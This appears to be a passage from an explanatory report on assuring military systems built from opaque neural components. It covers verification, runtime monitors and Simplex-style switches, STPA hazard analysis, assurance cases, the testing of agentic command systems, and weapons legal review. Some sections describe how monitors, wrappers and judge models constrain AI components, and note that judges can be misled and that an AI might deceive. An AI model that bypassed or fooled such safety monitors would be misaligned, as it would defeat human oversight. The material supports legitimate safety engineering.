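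They ran the networks on about 2.7 million inputs and grouped nearby inputs that had the same correct answer. They then used a verification tool to check whether the networks gave that answer throughout the region around each group. They proved that the networks gave no wrong answers in 125 regions, and ruled out particular wrong answers in another 52. In one region, for example, the network always correctly reports that there is no conflict. The tool also found inputs that produced wrong answers, and the developers confirmed these errors.

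These results establish more than any number of trials inside the same regions could. But they cover only those regions, and each concerns a single recommendation rather than a whole encounter between two aircraft. Researchers have since found collisions when running collision-avoidance networks of this family in closed loop.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning connects what a component does to what the whole system does. Engineers divide the system into two parts, M₁ and M₂, and choose a safety property P that the whole system must satisfy. They then look for an assumption A about how M₂ behaves. The basic rule is:

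⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

The first expression means that any system containing M₁ satisfies P as long as it also satisfies A. The second means that M₂ satisfies A without any further assumption. The symbol ∥ joins the two parts, so the conclusion is that the complete system satisfies P.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu illustrate the rule with a car that has to stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. M₁ is the braking system and the vehicle, and M₂ is a network that recognises lights. Engineers can show that the car stops in time if the network outputs "red", but they then have to show that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. Such statements are the kind of contract that some testers want from every supplier. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu would prove the network's contract only for certain regions of images and use a monitor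 to trigger a safe response to any image outside them.

The search aircraft is more complicated because its planner and detector depend on each other. The planner needs the detector to be reliable, and the detector is reliable only if the planner flies the aircraft close enough to get clear images. Engineers have versions of the rule for such cases, in which they show that both contracts hold at the start and that, if both have held so far, they will hold at the next step.

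### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the basic rule to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet receives a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

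M₁ was the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ was the camera and the network. Instead of guessing an assumption, the researchers generated one:

1. They built a simple model of M₁. In its coarsest version, the aircraft can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and it can point left, straight ahead or right. The controller can steer left, steer right or go straight on.
2. They checked the model with perfect estimates and found no failures. Any remaining danger therefore had to come from wrong estimates.
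3. They let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and a program found every sequence that could break one of the limits. It worked backwards from each failure to include positions from which no later estimate could save the aircraft.
4. The program removed those sequences. The remaining ones formed the weakest assumption, which means that it allows every sequence of estimates that is certain to keep the aircraft safe and rules out all others.

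Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre and points straight ahead. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is left of centre and pointing right, the controller goes straight on, as it would have done with the correct estimate, so the error is harmless and the assumption allows it. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is left of centre and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. The next estimate has to make the controller steer left, because going straight on would take the aircraft off the taxiway and steering right again would turn it too far. The assumption therefore allows only the three of the nine possible estimates that produce a left turn.

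The assumption is much simpler than the model it came from. The coarsest model of M₁ had 99 states and its assumption had 7. The most detailed model, with 303 possible estimates, had 92,709 states and its assumption had 301. The program generated that assumption in about 82 seconds on a laptop.

To complete the proof, the researchers would have had to show that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption. They considered this infeasible because the network is complex and nobody can model every change in light and weather. Instead, they proposed a monitor that compares each new estimate with the assumption while the aircraft is moving, and stops the system if the sequence of estimates is no longer one of the safe ones. The monitor is a runtime limit, a simple mechanism that keeps a running system within safe bounds and that engineers can verify separately.

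The researchers used 11,108 images to measure how often the network's estimates were wrong. In one set of measurements, when the aircraft was right of centre, the network placed it in the centre 39.8% of the time. They then calculated how often the monitor would step in. It was almost certain to do so eventually, although this took much longer with a more accurate network. The monitor makes the system safe but interrupts its operation, which may be acceptable for an aircraft on the ground. The search aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it would need another safe response, such as climbing and flying home.

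The guarantee also assumes that every command moves the aircraft exactly as intended, which lets the monitor track its true position from the sequence of estimates alone. A gust of wind or a slippery surface could move a real aircraft somewhere else without changing that sequence.

Although this study is one of the clearest examples of reasoning from components to a system, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues never looked inside the neural network. They did need to understand the controller, which makes the method hard to apply to the search aircraft, where the planner is also a neural network. The researchers wrote down how the controller responds to each estimate, but the aircraft team could not do the same for the planner's response to each map. The researchers leave systems with several learned components to future work. A buyer who wanted this kind of guarantee now would have good reason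 to choose a conventional planner.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents and how it affects the output. Suppose the test team suspects that a detector recognises tanks partly by the tracks they leave in mud. The team could investigate in four steps:

1. Run the detector on photographs with and without muddy tracks, and record the activity in one of its middle layers. This might produce 500 numbers for each photograph.
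2. Look for a combination of those numbers that is high when there are tracks and low when there are none. Researchers call such a combination a feature.
3. Run the detector on photographs of tanks in mud, but reduce the feature to its usual value for dry ground. Leave everything else alone and let the network finish its calculation. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the feature affects the result.
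4. Change other combinations of numbers by the same amount. If the score falls just as far, the team has shown only that disturbing the network makes it work badly.

The intervention in step 3 is essential because a network may carry information about mud without using it to recognise tanks, and step 2 would find the same match whether or not the network used it. Interventions can also mislead, because the altered activity may be unlike anything real photographs produce, or the network may have another way of reaching the same answer. The team should therefore use its finding to make a prediction, such as a lower detection rate on dry ground, and test it with new photographs or flights.

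These steps work only if someone already suspects the mud. Researchers can instead train a second network to break the detector's activity down into a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active for any one image. They then examine the images that activate each feature and look for what those images have in common. This may reveal something that nobody thought to test, but a person still has to interpret the images and could be wrong.

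In 2020, Porter and colleagues described an early form of this work, in which researchers labelled parts of images and looked for statistical links between the labels and activity inside the network. They called it extremely labour-intensive and said it had mixed success. Researchers have since developed the methods a good deal and begun to test how often these methods reveal deliberately planted faults.

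A finding of this kind differs from an explanation offered to a user. A heat map shown to a soldier is meant to help them accept or reject one output, often within seconds. The husky and flute maps show that a heat map can look convincing but reveal very little. A test team has weeks to look for a claim that covers many inputs and that further tests can prove wrong. The team could use a heat map for ideas, as long as it tested them by intervention.

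### What inspection could deliver

People who favour inspection differ in what they expect from it. Porter and colleagues think that a good model of a system's decisions would let testers run fewer tests and tell operators where the system will work. The only alternatives they see are testing everything, which is impossible, and accepting an unknown risk, which they expect would cost soldiers' lives. They still want realistic trials of the whole system. Păsăreanu and colleagues hope for guarantees about the complete system, at least while its inputs or estimates stay within proven limits.

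Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are very large networks trained for many purposes. They would concentrate on the contracts between components, the interfaces, and the steps that translate one component's output into a form that another can use. They do not think engineers should try to prove that the foundation model itself is correct.

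This could help when components are retrained often. If the detector company replaces its network, the team might only have to show that the new version meets the old contract, instead of verifying the whole aircraft again. How much work this saves depends on how complete the contract is. If the contract covers how often the detector finds cars but not which ones it misses, a new version could meet it and still send the aircraft to different parts of the field.

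### Specifying "pedestrian" or "combatant"

A common objection is that engineers cannot verify a component unless someone can state exactly what it should do. Nobody can write a formal definition that covers every image of a pedestrian, including people who are crouching, carrying a door or half hidden by a bus. Bensalem and colleagues argue that engineers can make conventional software extremely reliable because they have specifications for it, and that machine learning is unlikely to become as reliable because it lacks them. A proof about small changes to a photograph avoids the problem only by relying on a person's label for that photograph. It does not define a pedestrian or cover photographs that look quite different.

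"Combatant" is an even harder category than "pedestrian". People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but a complete image may not show whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities. That can depend on what the person has been doing and why, and international law does not define direct participation.

One reply is that engineers can state contracts in terms of outputs and their consequences. The taxiway researchers specified which estimates would keep the aircraft safe, including some wrong ones, without defining what a centre line looks like. A similar contract could require a driverless car to slow down whenever its detector reports a pedestrian or an unknown object within the car's stopping distance, and engineers can check this without defining a pedestrian.

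Zheng and colleagues would also have the detector accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with the evidence for it, the place and time it applies to, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions in which it is likely to be reliable. When those conditions no longer hold, the detector should report "unknown". On the search aircraft, the detector could report poor evening light so that the planner doesn't rely on the usual false-alarm rate of 5%.

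This reply answers part of the objection. The contract ensures that the car responds properly to the detector's report, but someone still has to find out how often the detector reports "clear" when a person is in the road. Bensalem and colleagues accept that error rates are a fairly simple specification for object detection in images. Testers can measure those rates on human-labelled images. This gives a statistical result for the conditions in those images, not a proof.

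Testers can use surveying instruments to check an estimate on the taxiway, and they can usually rely on people's labels for pedestrians. But informed people may disagree about whether someone is a combatant, so testers may have no agreed answers against which to measure an error rate. A contract could instead limit a weapon to targets that instruments can identify, such as a working radar transmitter. Nobody would then need to define a combatant, but the weapon could no longer do the task for which its makers wanted an opaque detector.

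## The view that only the assembled system can be assured

A contract protects a system only from problems its writers anticipated. Engineers who want to assure the assembled system therefore start with the harm it must not cause and work down to the components. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case for this approach.

### Safety as a property of the whole

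Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system work together and does not belong to any one of them. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining a single valve, because the effect of opening the valve depends on the rest of the plant. A valve that opens whenever it receives the command is reliable, but it can still help cause an explosion if the command comes at the wrong moment.

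NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 to an interaction failure, in which a system fails although every component does what its own tests allowed. Investigators never recovered the craft, but they concluded that the jolt of its legs unfolding had most likely triggered the sensors that detect a landing, and that the software, following its written requirements, had then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

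Leveson therefore treats accidents as failures of control. People, software and organisations act as controllers that must keep a process within limits, and an accident follows when their commands fail to do so. For the search aircraft, it is important to identify which of the planner's commands could lead to harm, and in what circumstances.

This argument shows that good component results are not enough, but component results are still useful, because a detector that misses half of all cars in haze will miss them on any aircraft. The argument is also not a case for black-box testing, since an analyst has to know a good deal about the design to work out which component controls what.

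### A hazard analysis of the search aircraft

Leveson's method for finding dangerous commands is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it to government test teams and sets out four steps, which would apply to the search aircraft as follows:

1. Define the loss. The team wants to prevent a collision with a crewed aircraft in the neighbouring airspace. The hazard that could lead to it is the search aircraft leaving its assigned area.
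2. Draw the control loop. The planner sends waypoints to an autopilot, which steers the aircraft. Satellite navigation reports the aircraft's position, and the camera, detector and tracker supply the planner's map. An operator can order the aircraft home.
3. Find unsafe control actions. A controller can cause a hazard by giving a command, by failing to give it, by giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by continuing it for too long or too short a time. Here, the planner gives a waypoint so near the edge that the aircraft cannot turn round inside its area.
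4. Ask how this could happen. The planner may have trained in a simulator without wind, or false alarms in evening light may keep drawing it to the edge.

The third step leads to a constraint that engineers can calculate. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the aircraft turns in a circle with a radius of about 71 metres. If it flies straight towards the edge and starts to turn at a waypoint 50 metres inside, it will overshoot the edge by about 21 metres. With a wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the edge, it needs about 135 metres to turn. The aircraft must therefore always have at least that distance ahead of it when it is heading for the edge.

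The planner company could have shown that every waypoint lay inside the area, and the autopilot's maker could have shown that the aircraft reached every waypoint. Both results would be correct, but the aircraft would still leave its area. The team can find this problem without knowing how the planner chooses waypoints. The fourth step is harder with an opaque planner, because the team can list possible causes but may be unable to tell which are real.

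The Department of Defense reports that in 2023 a team used STPA on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the required airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear when control passed between the person and the network, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might have been dangerous.

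This is good evidence that the earlier processes had missed problems. It does not show how many problems STPA missed, or whether another team would have found the same 50. STPA's results depend on the analysts' skill and do not include the probability of each failure.

### A runtime limit in flight control

Once engineers have a constraint, they can build a mechanism that enforces it. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design that lets a system use an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a switching rule determines which of the two controls the system. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

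On the search aircraft, the learned planner would be the unverified controller. The fallback would bank the aircraft at 30 degrees, turn it away from the edge and fly it to the centre of the area. The aircraft is recoverable when the fallback can still keep it inside the area. Near a straight edge, this means the aircraft has at least 135 metres left before it reaches the edge.

The switching rule has to act before the aircraft stops being recoverable. Suppose it checks the position once a second. The aircraft can travel at most 30 metres towards the edge between checks, at 20 metres per second plus a 10-metre wind. If d is the present distance to the edge in metres, the planner may keep control only if:

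d − 30 ≥ 135

The fallback therefore takes over whenever d is below 165 metres. A real rule would add a margin for errors in the reported position and for the time the aircraft takes to roll into its turn.

| Part | What engineers must prove about it |
|---|---|
| Learned planner | It cannot bypass the switch or use up the computing time that the other parts need |
| Fallback | It keeps the aircraft inside the area from every recoverable position, in any wind up to 10 metres per second |
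| Switching rule | It acts while the aircraft is still recoverable, even if the planner gives the worst possible command |

The design suits opaque components because engineers do not have to prove that the planner chooses good waypoints. However, the protection reduces the area in which the aircraft can fly. If the rule ignored the direction of flight, it would keep the aircraft out of a strip 165 metres wide along every edge, although the camera could still see into the strip. The strip would take up 55% of a square with one-kilometre sides and 13% of a square with five-kilometre sides.

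This limit works because instruments can measure position and wind without a learned component. Enforcing a rule against flying low over people would require knowing where the people are. If the detector supplied that information, the rule would fail whenever the detector missed someone. Staying within a limit also doesn't show that the aircraft does its job, since it could stay inside its area all day and find no vehicles.

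The Department of Defense describes such a mechanism as a deterministic "wrapper" and says that certifiers can accept weaker evidence about the rest of the system when a validated wrapper is on board. It also suggests that the monitor might use machine learning to spot unusual behaviour. That would add another opaque component to the part meant to compensate for opacity, so the weaker evidence would be hard to justify unless a simple rule could still override the monitor.

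### A small assurance case

The wind calculation, the switching rule and the test flights do not yet amount to a reason for trusting the aircraft. Someone has to explain how they fit together, which is the purpose of an assurance case. A small, invented one might read:

- Claim: in winds of up to 10 metres per second, the search aircraft stays inside its assigned area.
- Argument: the aircraft can leave only if the planner bypasses the switch, the switch acts too late, the fallback fails to turn the aircraft, or the reported position is wrong. The evidence deals with each of these.
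- Evidence: a review shows that every command passes through the switch. A proof covers the switching rule and the fallback. In 60 flights, testers ordered the aircraft out of its area, and it turned back every time. Its reported position was never wrong by more than 5 metres.
- Stated doubt: all 60 flights took place at one airfield under an open sky. Jamming could make the reported position wrong by much more than 5 metres.

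Sixty flights alone would provide little evidence about a rare failure. Here they also test whether the real aircraft behaves as calculated, so they support a claim that covers more than those flights.

The doubt is just as useful. The team could add a second way of measuring position, or it could narrow the claim to places where nobody is jamming the signal. If it does neither, the person who approves the aircraft can at least see what remains unresolved. The Department of Defense calls such doubts "defeaters" and wants teams to document them with any answer. It admits that judging overall confidence in a case can be difficult. A proof and 60 flights are different kinds of evidence, and there is no simple way to combine them.

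### What official guidance asks for

Like Porter and colleagues, the Department of Defense is concerned that testers cannot tell how an opaque component will perform in untested situations. It warns that the whole system may behave unpredictably as a result, and adds that large conventional programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse.

The department therefore concludes that testers need to test the complete system comprehensively. But it also estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, which it says effectively rules out such testing. It deals with this by dividing the work and combining the evidence.

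Testers divide it in two ways. They break the mission into tasks and ask where, when, how and with whom the system must perform each one. The search aircraft would have to reach its area, search it, report what it found and return, while keeping clear of other aircraft. Testers also break the system into functions such as sensing, perception, planning and control. They then build up the evidence in a cycle:

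1. Test one component, such as the detector and its camera, in a very large number of cheap simulations.
2. Use the results to find where performance starts to change. Conditions in which the component is certain to fail or to succeed easily teach testers little.
3. Run a few accurate and expensive tests in the most informative conditions.
4. Compare the results. If they disagree, the simulation is probably wrong, so correct it and run it again.
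5. Add another component or a wider range of conditions, and repeat the cycle until the complete system takes part in realistic exercises.
6. Combine everything into one assurance argument for the person who decides on certification.

The department says that no single method is sufficient and that integration tests cannot reveal every unexpected behaviour. It wants testing to continue after the system enters service, partly because many of the most serious failures are rare. It also recommends instruments that record a system's internal state, though Porter and colleagues found suppliers refusing to allow such instruments in 2020. The guidance therefore uses component inspection as one source of evidence in the assurance case for the whole system.

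The department expects the benefits of this process to outweigh its cost, but does not compare it with programmes that worked differently. The share of failures in these tests also does not give the failure rate to expect in normal use, because testers deliberately choose the hardest and most informative conditions.

The guidebook advises developmental testers. Operational testers, who judge the complete system together with the people who operate it, have their own manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, which the department issued in December 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It makes senior people answerable for the risks of AI throughout a system's life, and it applies alongside older safety rules that require project teams to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Both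 countries use trials and written arguments, but the American manual is mainly about trials, while the British rules give more weight to the written case and the people responsible for it.

### When the components are agents

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. An agent here is a language model with a memory, tools and a program that lets it work through many steps towards a goal. The Pentagon promised to test the network rigorously. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence such testing could justify in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*.

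They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO publications, and worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a description stated it or directly implied it. This left eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken:

| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents put together new actions while they work |
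| They can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools and platforms | The set can grow after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Small differences at one step change all the later steps |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour while the software version stays the same |
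| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation changes |
| A component's test results predict its behaviour inside the system | Agents receive text that other agents wrote during the run |
| An operator can supervise the system | Agents may be too opaque, too fast or too numerous to follow |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak part of an assurance case for agents is usually the argument. A team can state a clear claim and run every required test, and still have no good reason to think that the results describe the system in service. In one of their examples, a system keeps a picture of ships and aircraft up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with real observations, and these guesses affect its later behavior. The version number does not change, so nothing prompts anyone to repeat the tests.

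The findings on joining components, or composability, concern two conditions. A component must behave inside the system much as it did in its own tests, and engineers must be able to work out the system's behaviour from the components and their specified interactions. In conventional systems, engineers specify an interface when they design it, which gives testers something definite to test. Between two agents, the interface is often ordinary language that one agent writes during the run and the other interprets.

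Combining agents can cause trouble in four ways. The group may do something that nobody can trace to one agent. Agents may produce answers that are valid separately but contradict one another. An error may seem more credible as one agent after another repeats it. The way engineers connect the agents can affect the outcome as much as the choice of agents. Richard and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a planning system in which different agents work on supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them.

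Testing the whole group does not automatically solve the problem. In one cited finding, seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers therefore have to measure that variation first to tell whether a change to the group made a difference.

The search aircraft is an easier case in most respects. Its detector passes boxes and scores to the tracker in a fixed format, its number of tools does not grow, and it does not need to remember anything between flights. Richard and colleagues exclude conventional machine learning from their study, so their conclusions do not automatically apply to the aircraft. The assumption about component results is still doubtful here, because the tracker company may have tested its product on detections unlike those this detector produces in evening light.

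### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues then asked what testers would have to show for the argument to hold. They derived ten claims and looked for methods that could support each one:

| Claim | A possible method and its weakness |
|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in a limited role and setting | Sample scenarios from declared conditions, as developers of driverless cars do. Wartime conditions are harder to declare |
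| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Have another model judge every step. Such judges can be misled |
| The system checks its most serious actions against rules before it takes them | Block forbidden actions automatically. Broad goals are hard to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeat the same task many times. A good average can hide instability |
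| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay runs with altered memories. Few systems record where a memory came from |
| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Trace and repair everything that relied on the error. Harm may come first |
| Differences between component results and group behaviour are measured, limited and explained | Repeat scenarios with the agents connected differently. The number of arrangements grows quickly |
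| Testers can observe and describe the interfaces between agents | Alter messages and watch what later agents do. The possible messages are endless |
| Testers can trace a failure to its source and see how errors spread | Insert known faults. A check may pass a message that is well formed but false |
| Testers can detect new abilities or goals that appear in the group | Monitor behaviour over time. Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

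The researchers do not think the published record supports a broad claim that such a system is safe or reliable. They think evidence could support narrower claims if the methods mature: that an agent works within a bounded mission, that testers can judge the steps it takes, that the system enforces certain rules while it runs, and that its variation between runs is known. Some of this evidence can come only from systems already in service. The decision to field a system would therefore be ongoing, with a date or event at which the evidence expires and a named owner for each remaining uncertainty.

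On the search aircraft, the claim about staying inside the area could become invalid whenever a company replaced its component. People who rely on contracts disagree in practice, since Zheng and colleagues' approach could allow a new detector onto the aircraft once it met the old contract. Richard and colleagues support reopening the case for a whole group of agents after any change in its members or structure, because safe agents do not always make a safe group. Their rule is more cautious, but it could become too expensive if a supplier retrained its network every few weeks.

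The study has important limits, which its authors state. They read only public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They reasoned about how agents affect test methods but ran no tests. They used personal contacts to choose the dozen experts they interviewed, and many of the methods they discuss come from papers that no journal has yet reviewed. They also did not assess how well operators can supervise agents, although armed forces often offer human oversight as the main safeguard. The eight assumptions are best read as a checklist for a test team.

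### What researchers have studied so far

In a much larger survey, *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and other autonomous software and reached a similar view of component testing. They describe five ways in which such systems violate the assumptions of simple component tests: repeated runs differ, failures arise between components, goals are hard to specify, surroundings change, and evidence goes out of date. They conclude that testers should judge whole sequences of actions in context.

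The largest group of papers, 105 in all, deals mainly with how well agents behave on tasks, while only 14 papers deal mainly with whether evidence remains valid over time. Of the 105, 97 contribute a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, and none contributes an assurance case. Of the 47 papers on groups of agents, 36 contribute a benchmark and none contributes an assurance case. Two-thirds of the 262 studies used simulated surroundings, and about a fifth used real ones.

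These counts suggest that researchers have produced many scores and few arguments about what the scores mean for a system in use. The categories may exaggerate the gap, since papers about assurance cases are likely to count as papers on regulation, and 20 of the 35 papers in that category contribute one. The survey covers only where researchers have published, so it cannot show which methods work. Mirto and colleagues warn that one person selected the papers, that nobody assessed their quality, and that about half the records came from a single engineering database. Without the papers found only in that database, the share on regulation falls from 13.4% to 3.9%.

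### The Nimrod objection

Critics of assurance cases say they can become a way to justify a decision already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, which the aircraft's makers and the Ministry of Defence completed in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died.

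Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They had left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the work went forward as if it were complete. He thought a careful safety case would have been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire.

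Leveson shares some of the critics' concern. She has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe instead. People who agree that safety is a property of the whole system disagree on this point. Some want an assurance case to be the main product of testing, while Leveson puts more trust in hazard analysis.

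Defenders of assurance cases reply that the Nimrod team did the work badly and that two changes would help. First, people outside the project should look for faults and have the authority to reject the case. After the review, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently of the teams that run the aircraft. Second, the case should record doubts openly, as in the search aircraft's case. If 40% of the hazards are still open, that figure should be on the first page, where the person who signs the approval will see it.

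Both changes make it harder to hide a known problem, but they help less with opaque components, which may have problems nobody has imagined, such as a detector's reliance on muddy tracks. Armed forces could plant known faults in a test system and its safety case, then count how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who finds a serious doubt may be unable to resolve it if the supplier will not open the component for inspection and the relevant conditions are too rare or dangerous to test. The approving officer must then either narrow the claim until it no longer depends on the answer or refuse to approve the system.

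## The view that some opaque combinations should not be fielded

Some governments, lawyers and campaigners want international law to require that refusal for weapons. They argue that if neither inspection nor testing can establish the limits of what a combination of opaque components will do, armed forces cannot use it lawfully, and states should prohibit it or restrict it to places where its mistakes cannot harm civilians. The main proposals differ over whether people must understand the weapon's effects or its inner workings.

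### Effects and workings

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. The rules would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents people from adequately understanding, predicting and explaining the weapons' effects. They would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Armed forces could use the rest only within limits on the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and only where a person can step in and switch the weapon off. The Red Cross again called for both prohibitions in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

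Because the first prohibition depends on effects, it would not cover every weapon that contains a neural network. Suppose an army put a small warhead on the search aircraft and let it attack any vehicle that the detector labelled as military. Over farmland, nobody could say which vehicles it would attack, so the prohibition would apply. Over an enemy airfield with no civilians, a commander could predict the effects fairly well without understanding the detector, because the worst mistake would be to attack the wrong military vehicle.

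The campaign group Article 36 is more concerned with how a weapon works. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's inner workings. Civilian law already imposes similar duties for some automated systems, including a duty to explain decisions to the people they harm. The group says its requirement would prohibit "certain forms of system functioning", which the paper's summary does not list. The group is concerned about technology whose functioning people cannot effectively understand or explain. A strict version of the requirement would exclude the armed search aircraft even over the airfield.

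The two ideas give different results in some invented cases:

| Weapon and use | Ban on unpredictable effects | Strict requirement of explicability |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that reacts to speed and course, far from any air route | Allows it | Allows it |
| Simple anti-tank munition, active for a month beside a farm road | Excludes it | Allows it |
| Armed search aircraft over an airfield without civilians | Probably allows it | Excludes it |
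| Armed search aircraft over farmland | Excludes it | Excludes it |

The munition shows why explicability would not be enough by itself. People may know that it reacts to heavy vehicles without being able to say whether a tank or a tractor will pass first. Article 36 presents explicability as one part of a wider set of rules, and the other rules could deal with such a weapon.

It is also hard to say what would count as an explanation. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) describes surrogate models, which are simple, readable programs that engineers fit to a network's outputs. These only approximate the network, and some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". A supplier could satisfy a loosely written law with a surrogate model that was wrong about the conditions that mattered most. Marijan also asks whether a commander needs to understand how every node of an AI system connects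 to the others. For the search aircraft, perhaps nobody could teach a commander those connections.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Many states already have to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol, which shares its name with the campaign group, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

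William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that those conducting these reviews consider the circumstances in which armed forces intend to use the weapon. If the forces later want to use it in other circumstances, they need further legal advice.

Among other rules, reviewers apply the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) of the protocol. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that nobody can direct at one or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Germany's V-2 rockets in the Second World War could hit a city but not a chosen factory in it. A disease released among soldiers could spread to civilians.

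An unpredictable autonomous weapon might break the rule against indiscriminate weapons. Opacity alone would not break it, because the rule concerns what a weapon can do rather than what people know about it. If a learned detector distinguished tanks from tractors perfectly, a weapon that used it would not be indiscriminate just because nobody could explain how the detector worked. But the reviewer might have no way to establish that the weapon was not indiscriminate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to treat doubt. Supporters of a ban think a state should have to show that it can direct a weapon and limit its effects before using it, because civilians would otherwise bear the risk of whatever the testers had missed.

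### Facts that the reviewer needs

The reviewer depends on testers for much of the evidence. Suppose the armed aircraft's detector finds 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. With 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles on the roads, it will select an average of 4.5 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so 69% of its targets will be civilian. With 50 military and 5 civilian vehicles, it will select an average of 45 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 1 target in 450 will be civilian. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but only the second result could plausibly satisfy a reviewer.

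The reviewer therefore needs facts about the complete weapon and its intended use:

| What the reviewer has to decide | What the tester can supply |
|---|---|
| Can people direct the weapon at a military objective? | How often the complete system selects the wrong kind of object |
| Can they limit its effects? | The greatest area, duration and number of attacks, with evidence that the software cannot override these limits |
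| Can a commander estimate the harm to civilians? | How the error rate changes with light, weather and surroundings |
| How long will the review remain valid? | Which changes to a component, its data or its use would make the results out of date |

Boothby adds that tests must reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data that the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform. Testers must also assess whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed, for example because of bias, hacking, corrupted software or deception by the AI. Such a warning would not cover every error, because a system can work as designed and still perform its task incorrectly.

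Boothby also says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, and must test for all of them. This may be possible for a gun that reacts only to speed and course, but nobody can know that the list is complete for an opaque detector. If the detector relied on muddy tracks, for example, that factor would be missing from the list until someone suspected it. Taken literally, this condition would keep most learned components out of weapons, although he does not draw that conclusion.

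### Boothby's questions about linked systems

Boothby wrote his article after a US Cyber Command legal conference in April 2026 and set it out as ten questions and thoughts. He asks whether good test results can justify using a system when nobody knows how it turns inputs into outputs, since it might be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons.

He then asks whether people can explain separately what each of several linked AI systems contributes to a combined output, or whether combining them makes the overall performance impossible to explain. If it does, his doubts about unexplained test results and indiscriminate attacks apply to the whole combination. He does not answer the question. On the search aircraft, an explanation from each company would not be enough, because someone would still have to work out how a low score in one image led the aircraft to fly away from a car.

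Boothby leans towards degrees of trust instead of a general ban. He thinks states are more likely to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree than as an absolute standard, because an absolute standard would prevent them from buying any system that fell short of it. They would probably set a different threshold for each use, based on the system's function and the likely consequences of a mistake. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to go to war or use a nuclear weapon might require a ten. Other uses of force would probably require a high or very high score.

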